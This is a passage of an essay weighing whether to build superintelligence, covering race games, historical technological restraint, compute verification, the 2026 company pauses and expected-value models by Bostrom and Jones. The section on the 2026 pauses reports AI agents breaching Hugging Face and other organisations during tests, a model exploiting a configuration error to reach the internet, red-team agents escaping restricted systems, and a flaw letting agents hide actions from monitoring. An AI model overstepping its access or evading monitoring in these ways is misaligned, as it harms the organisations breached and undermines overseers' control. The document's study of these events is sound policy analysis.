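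In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, holding back can be the better choice even for a player who doesn't fully trust its rival. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one ninth. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work.

This depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. If that outcome were worth −50, the state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe such a case, in which the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cared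 only about survival would build. It would hold back only if it could reduce the chance that China would build to below 10%, so an agreement would need reliable inspection as well as goodwill.

Other researchers disagree about which game this is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to a game of this kind could create conditions for cooperation.

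Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, worked out when each diagnosis is correct. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, with none. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely to the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −C to both. A further number, σ, stands for uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and a higher σ makes the result of the race less predictable. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

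| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause, even if the rival races, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. A fourth possibility arises when one state is well ahead, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

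A pause in this model also differs from one in Katzke and Futerman's game. If both states pause here, one of them still wins eventually, but safely. If both consider defeat as bad as extinction (W = 1 and C = 0) and σ is 0.1, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.5 when both pause and 0.425 when both race, but a state that races alone gets about 0.7. The states in Katzke and Futerman's game view defeat the same way but do not want to race, because if both hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses to it. A short pause before the contest resumes may therefore be harder to maintain than a lasting halt, even though it seems like a smaller commitment.

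Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimate of C is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and an executive order that President Biden signed the same year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, preparing to win a race could lead the United States to start the one it fears.

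### Technologies that people have left alone

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, searched history for technologies that people delayed or gave up. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has since counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more study.

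Restraint is hard to tell apart from loss of interest. A country that cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because it is expensive isn't showing restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time also gave a short range. Maas concedes that motives are often hard to establish, and also warns against assuming that any technology people dropped could never have worked. People probably underestimate how often restraint has succeeded, because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were.

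AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would fall on others. The group has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, here the spraying of particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the estimated benefit is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a yearly outlay of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
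- Nuclear power, which Italy banned and American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by slower methods, though such trials might have saved more than a month.

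These sums show that people may not pursue a technology even when it has great value to society. No single actor necessarily gave up that much, because the benefits of a cooler climate or cleaner air go to everybody, and a drug company can't charge for every death it prevents. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, and it expects AI companies to profit more easily from the value of their product.

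Officials tend to refuse approval because the public blames them when something they approved goes wrong and gives them little credit when it goes well. Nuclear regulators had this motive, and AI regulators might too. Limiting the use of nuclear power also slowed its development, because engineers who built few reactors didn't learn to build them cheaply. But preventing most reactors prevents most of the danger from reactors, whereas a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a ban on AI as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power could still fail.

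Maas is cautious about AI for other reasons. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long effort with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model while they work on the next.

### Four cases from biology

Biology offers four closer comparisons, in which people foresaw a danger and at least promised to keep away from it.

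In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. The halt lasted about seven months. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk, and the American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Nobody inspected laboratories during the halt. The field was small, its members knew one another's work, and Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere had respected the halt.

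Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many countries soon banned making a baby the same way. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding, and no international body checks compliance. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Almost thirty years after Dolly, no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. Such norms don't stop everyone, though. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, against a similar consensus, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

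The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical warning about secret cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted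 in 1992 that it had existed.

Restraint on mirror life is the most recent of the four. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such an organism, warned in the journal *Science* that it might escape immune systems and natural predators and spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could make one. So far, researchers have only promised not to do something they can't yet do. The promise is less than two years old, and it relies on funders and colleagues to notice a breach.

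| | Profit at stake | Military value | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small in 1974, large within a decade | Some | Low, but in a small field |
| Human cloning | Small | None | Low during the work; a genetic test could identify a clone |
| Soviet biological weapons | None | High | Low, because vaccine plants use similar equipment |
| Mirror life | Small, since mirror-image drugs don't need living cells | Doubtful, since the organism would threaten its makers too | Low, but few laboratories have the skills |
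| Frontier AI | Very large | High | High for big data centres, low for what they compute |

None of the four combines large profits with high military value, as AI does. Scientists paused recombinant DNA work for seven months before anyone had profited from it, and the one programme that generals valued went ahead in secret. AI is easier to detect than any of the four, because frontier training needs buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Whether states could rely on an agreement not to build therefore depends largely on how well inspectors could use these signs to detect violations.

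### Checking a limit on training compute

People who design agreements are drawn to training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, because chips, unlike capabilities, are physical objects. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise.

Katzke and Futerman expect satellites and other national intelligence methods to find the data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would provide further checks. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance without seeing so much that they threaten the inspected state's security. This gets harder the more a technology's civilian and military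 uses look alike, and the more widely a country uses it. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail for this reason. They think a treaty on superintelligence alone could work, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI and nobody would yet depend on it.

That is optimistic about what an inspector can see. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. AI Impacts notes that a centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is easy to recognise. Frontier developers also use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers.

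In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to look inside, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model made by DeepMind). His scheme has three parts:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model that they are training.
2. The developer keeps records of each run, and inspectors repeat parts of the calculation to confirm that the records really produce the snapshots.
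3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a secret stock.

The third part is feasible only because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. The scheme would still have to deal with chips bought before tracking began, and with engineers who tampered with their chips.

A fixed limit on compute would also become less effective as algorithms improved, because developers could reach the same capability with less compute. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. Bostrom expects completion for the same reason, but here the reasoning applies over years instead of centuries.

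Even perfect inspection might not be enough to keep an agreement stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* examines agreements that rely on chips able to prove or enforce how their owners use them. An agreement's stability depends partly on how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning. If an agreement only lets states check one another, each still has its chips and could restart at full speed on the day it leaves. If states expected the agreement to collapse this way, it would be unstable and dangerous. Chips that blocked forbidden runs would slow down a state that broke the agreement, since it would first have to defeat or replace them.

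Inspectors would also need to be careful about what they revealed. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, rivals take more risks when they learn how close they are to each other, but in a stag hunt, rivals have no reason to race if they learn that the other side is holding back. A good inspection would therefore confirm that nobody had exceeded the limit and disclose as little as possible about who would lead if the agreement broke down.

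### The company pauses of 2026

While governments discussed limits, two leading companies stopped some of their own work. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

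Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it described halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks, but it did not stop training altogether.

OpenAI's next pause was broader, covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes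 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. The day before the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

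The pauses show that a leading company can stop. OpenAI suspended its most valuable work at short notice, amid fierce competition, and survived. But each pause was unilateral and brief, and was meant to make further training safe enough to continue. None tested whether a company would stay stopped for years, or whether its rivals would stop with it.

A cancelled release is even weaker evidence that frontier AI could be left unbuilt. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Three days later, OpenAI was training its frontier models again.

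## Comparing the expected outcomes of building and not building

Even if developers and governments can hold back, that doesn't mean they should. Deciding whether careful building should score +5 or −2 in the three-option table requires measuring the outcomes with and without superintelligence in the same units, such as years of life or income.

### What not building is worth

Measured in years of life, the value of not building is the number of years people would live without more capable AI. Disease, ageing and other causes, which kill about 170,000 people a day, would continue to kill people. Wars, pandemics and existing AI would remain dangerous. Ordinary medical research would also continue, so the world would still change.

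People who delay building for ten years and regret it can still build later, whereas nobody can undo human extinction. This favours delay when the two options otherwise look about equal. But a fair comparison also has to include the losses from delay, which is irreversible for anyone who dies during it and could become permanent even if governments meant it to be short.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

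Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the best-known recent case that building is worth a large risk. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work, along with subjects such as digital minds that he thinks important but harder to handle.

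His simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching gives them more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk of death, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years is still worth 42 years on average.

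The 40-year figure is world life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30, rounded down. The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. Someone with a constant 0.07% chance of dying each year would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone at that level of risk. He calls this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

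Small errors in these inputs barely change the result. If people had 50 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would still be 96%. The result depends more on whether superintelligence would cure ageing for everyone and how much people value years in the distant future. Bostrom considers a benefit of only 20 extra years and also applies a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. Discounting at 3% a year has the same effect as an extra 3% chance of death each year, so it shrinks 40 years to about 18 and 1,400 to about 33. The table shows the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching.

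| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, and otherwise 40 | 77% |
| 1,400 years instead of 40, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, but life is twice as good after superintelligence | 72% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| 60 years instead of 40, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

People may also care less about a tenth century of life than about the next decade. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with a mild adjustment from health economics, which alone lowers the 97% figure to about 93%.

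Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the model's test, because the average would be 56 years. Most people would call that launch monstrous. Bostrom doesn't claim that the simple model settles what anyone should do, but its 97% figure is about average lifespans and shouldn't be quoted as an acceptable risk.

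The model also includes no outcome worse than death. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objects that AI could leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude to whoever controls it. If every failure were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Even if building AI raised everyone's life expectancy, it may still wrong people who never agreed to the risk.

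### How long to wait

Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with if people can launch later. In Bostrom's next model the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, and people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r for the rate at which the risk falls. Waiting another year stops being worthwhile once the risk has dropped to

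(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% of itself each year, for example, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
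| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and needn't last long when it is very fast. Someone who accepts the 97% result may still have good reason to wait nine years at a risk of 50%, because that result shows only that launching is better than never launching.

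These waits depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. This produces the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years but far too many early deaths, because most people alive today are not close to death. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a risk of 50% that fell by a tenth each year would justify a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. The justified wait would actually be somewhat shorter, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it grew older.

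Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research advances at a constant speed. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

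A pause of that kind comes after building, so it doesn't count as not building, and it relies on developers keeping a dangerous system contained while they study it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which shows that a model can do damage before anyone deploys it. If containment is unreliable, developers should be cautious earlier than Bostrom suggests.

Testing would make any pause more useful. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and the risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Developers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people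 in charge are willing to act on the results.

The best date also differs from person to person. Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years to each life. Someone with ten years left would gain from launching at any risk below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at risks below 25%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old, sick and poor, would make the best date earlier. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more, arguing that old age seems unattractive largely because of illness, which superintelligence might cure.

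A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would greatly strengthen the case for waiting to build it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that such a breakthrough would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, and their risk of dying during it would be no greater than their risk during a delay of less than ten years now. This is a strong reason to fund research on ageing whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

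Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For instance, if chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt on training, AI might leap ahead dangerously when the halt ended. He draws no policy conclusion from his models. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is understandable, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios it is best to finish the system sooner than developers otherwise would.

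### Counting future generations

The comparison changes a great deal if future people also matter. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a delay of decades would use up only a tiny part of a long future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely.

Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and this risk falls by a twentieth each year. Other dangers carry a combined 0.1% risk of extinction a year, which a successful launch would end. In Bostrom's model, which counts only people alive today, the best choice is to launch at once, because 10% is well below the threshold of 32%. If the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future, it is best to wait about 32 years, until the risk from launching is just under 2%. The first year of delay reduces the risk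 from launching by half a percentage point and adds only about a tenth of a point of other risk.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two dangers. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so the people who control a launch may want it earlier than is best for humanity as a whole.

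Critics of Bostrom's approach point out that existing people care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their children to be happy and want humanity to continue. Bostrom agrees that they do, and says he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complicated ethics. The critics and his defenders disagree about how strong these preferences are. His defenders cite falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as evidence that they are weak, while the critics cite rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Even a modest wish for humanity to survive would count against launching at a risk of 50%, let alone one near 97%.

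### Jones on income and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which an economics journal published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year they use it. He then asks how long they should keep using it.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average person, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

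(yearly risk) × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) < (yearly growth).

At a 1% risk, the left side starts at 6% and the right side is 10%, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the left side starts at 12%, so they should not use it at all. Jones describes both risks as "completely made up" and chose them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. At a 1% risk they should therefore stop when the ratio reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra income declines. Jones uses a standard formula for the well-being that a person gets from consumption c:

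u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Being dead counts as 0, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, while if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk.

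The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, well-being is 6 today under Jones's figures and can never exceed 7, however rich a person becomes. Infinite wealth would be worth a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. Jones's limit is half that, 7.1%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would make people much richer anyway.

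That 7.1% comes from Jones's second model, in which people choose once whether to adopt AI and face the whole risk at the start. He also lets AI halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
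|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than greater wealth. Jones explains that extra years are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so their value isn't capped the way the value of money is. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances. Someone who expects AI to bring great wealth but no longer lives should accept very little risk, unless they think γ is close to 1.

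These limits use American incomes, and poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average only 0.8%. The 4% limit assumes, as Jones's model does, that the growth reaches the poorer person.

In Jones's second model, if AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero, because there is more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, all future generations benefit, and giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk, to above 90% in one example. But that example compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If later generations could get the same longer lives from a safer AI or from ordinary medicine, adopting AI now would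 benefit them much less and still put all of them at risk.

Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better when safety work can lower the risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in his table of the best pauses. After correcting it, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

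In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast a society should adopt a promising technology when it doesn't yet know how dangerous the technology is. They conclude that adoption should be slow at first and faster later. Jones describes their result as showing that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are partly irreversible.

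Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of doing permanent damage worth −30. Adopting it now is worth +2 on average, which is better than never adopting it. But if a year of study would reveal whether the technology is good or bad, and would reduce the benefit by 1 point, waiting is worth +7.2 on average, because people would get 9 points if it was good and avoid the damage if it was bad. There would be less reason to wait if the damage were easy to repair.

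The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly when the damage it could do is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, because the possible damage then grows faster too. Companies also tend to adopt such technologies too quickly, because they don't bear all the harm they cause. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning together with limits on its use in particular sectors.

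Caution can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument applies best to harms that show up on a small scale first, such as fraud or bad medical advice. A hospital can try an AI system in one department and learn from its mistakes. It is less clear what a small trial would reveal about superintelligence, which might behave well until it had the power to do otherwise. Slow adoption also does nothing about dangers that arise during training and testing. If people would discover the worst risks only by exposing themselves to them, gradual adoption isn't cautious enough, and they would have to study those risks before training the system.

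### Whether the benefits are overstated

Bostrom and Jones assume that powerful AI would bring enormous benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter, disputes this. It rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their lives. A machine with every possible mental ability might solve any problem that can be solved, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take too long to help with something as urgent as climate change. A more limited machine might lack the abilities that the problem required.

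The chapter's best argument is that superintelligence may not solve problems such as climate change and poverty, which persist partly because solving them would require a great many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. Greater intelligence wouldn't automatically make governments cooperate. A solution must also work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone affected, and there may not be one. The chapter concludes that the hope of superintelligence doesn't justify substantial risks, such as making climate change worse by building more data centres.

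Its doubts about what AI can do look weaker after 2026. That October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that unchecked results might contain errors. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof needs no laboratory or patients. The record in biology is more disputed. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but *The New York Times* reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. More work also doesn't always produce a matching increase in results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described that month, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

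The argument about cooperation has held up better, but it doesn't apply equally to every benefit. Finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease is mainly a problem of knowledge, even if testing and distributing the cure would take years. Since the models of Bostrom and Jones depend mostly on medicine, the chapter would need to show that superintelligence couldn't speed up medicine much, but it hardly discusses this. It does give a reason to treat the benefit as uncertain. In Bostrom's simple model, assuming superintelligence has only a 10% chance of curing ageing lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 77%, which is still very high. If superintelligence could add only 20 years to people's lives, the chapter's doubts would matter more.

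Klotz goes further and questions whether general intelligence is valuable at all. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, whereas *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and able to eat many things, and there is no evidence that cleverness helped. Larger brains may protect individual animals, but one study Klotz cites found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they reproduce more slowly.

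Klotz also claims that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens its own species' existence. Humans invented nuclear weapons within about 10,000 years of inventing farming. Klotz argues that if powerful general abilities always bring powerful dangers, even an AI that shared human values would bring them, and those who want to build it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

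Some of this evidence is weak, as Klotz partly admits. Humans are the only species with general intelligence in his sense, so there is only one case, and its outcome is still unknown. The ancient species he lists are the survivors, and countless other simple species died out. His claim that only intelligence endangers its owner is also doubtful. Cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time and may have set off a severe ice age. Intelligence can also help protect a species from dangers that simpler species can't prevent, such as asteroid impacts. In 2022, NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small asteroid.

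The larger problem is that a species can last a long time, as horseshoe crabs have, without its members having lives that anyone would want. Klotz recognises that understanding and beauty may be valuable in themselves, but replies that the practical case for AI is about survival. Much of that case is about how long and how well individuals live, and we can learn little about that from the history of species. His argument matters more to people who care about humanity's distant future. For them, it also makes not building superintelligence look worse, since human intelligence will go on inventing dangerous things either way.

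### Estimates of the risk

Everything now depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty:

- In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records of prediction gave a median estimate of about 0.4% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%.
- In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, and the average was about 14%.
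- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that the risk of extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly.
- Carlsmith's figure is 10% or more, and Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques.

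The surveys predate the systems and accidents of 2026, so they may not show what the same people think now. The answers also depend on the wording. Quartz cites a median of 10% from a 2022 survey of AI experts, but that figure came from a question about humans failing to control AI. In the same survey, the median for extinction or permanent loss of power from AI in general was only 5%, even though that includes failures of control.

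The table below gives the results of four of the models at different levels of risk, when the only choice is between building now and never building. The last two columns use γ = 2 and growth of 10%.

| Risk from building now | Bostrom, no discounting (limit 97%) | Bostrom, 3% discounting (limit 44%) | Jones, growth only (limit 4.9%) | Jones, growth and longer lives (limit 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
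| 0.4% | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| 5% | Build | Build | Don't build, narrowly | Build |
| 25% | Build | Build | Don't build | Build |
| 50% | Build | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build |
| 99% | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build |

All four models give the same answer at a risk of 0.4%, and again at 99%, whatever the curvature or discount rate. Between those figures, where most of the estimates lie, the choice of model matters as much as the estimate. "Build" in the table means only that building now is better than never building, not that it is better than waiting. At a risk of 25%, waiting would be better under Bostrom's own timing formula if the risk were falling by a tenth each year.

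The models require as an input the chance of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence at a particular time. Experts' survey answers usually also cover futures in which nobody builds it, or in which developers build it only after decades of safety work. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in that time, may therefore think that building it carries a 10% risk. That is twice the limit in Jones's model with growth alone, whereas the survey answer of 5% would be right at the limit.

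## Consent, and the creation of minds that may suffer

A comparison of expected outcomes offsets one person's loss with another's gain, whether or not anyone agreed to the risk. Building superintelligence could therefore have the better expected outcome in every model by Bostrom and Jones and still wrong the people it endangers. If AI systems can suffer, building them may wrong the systems too.

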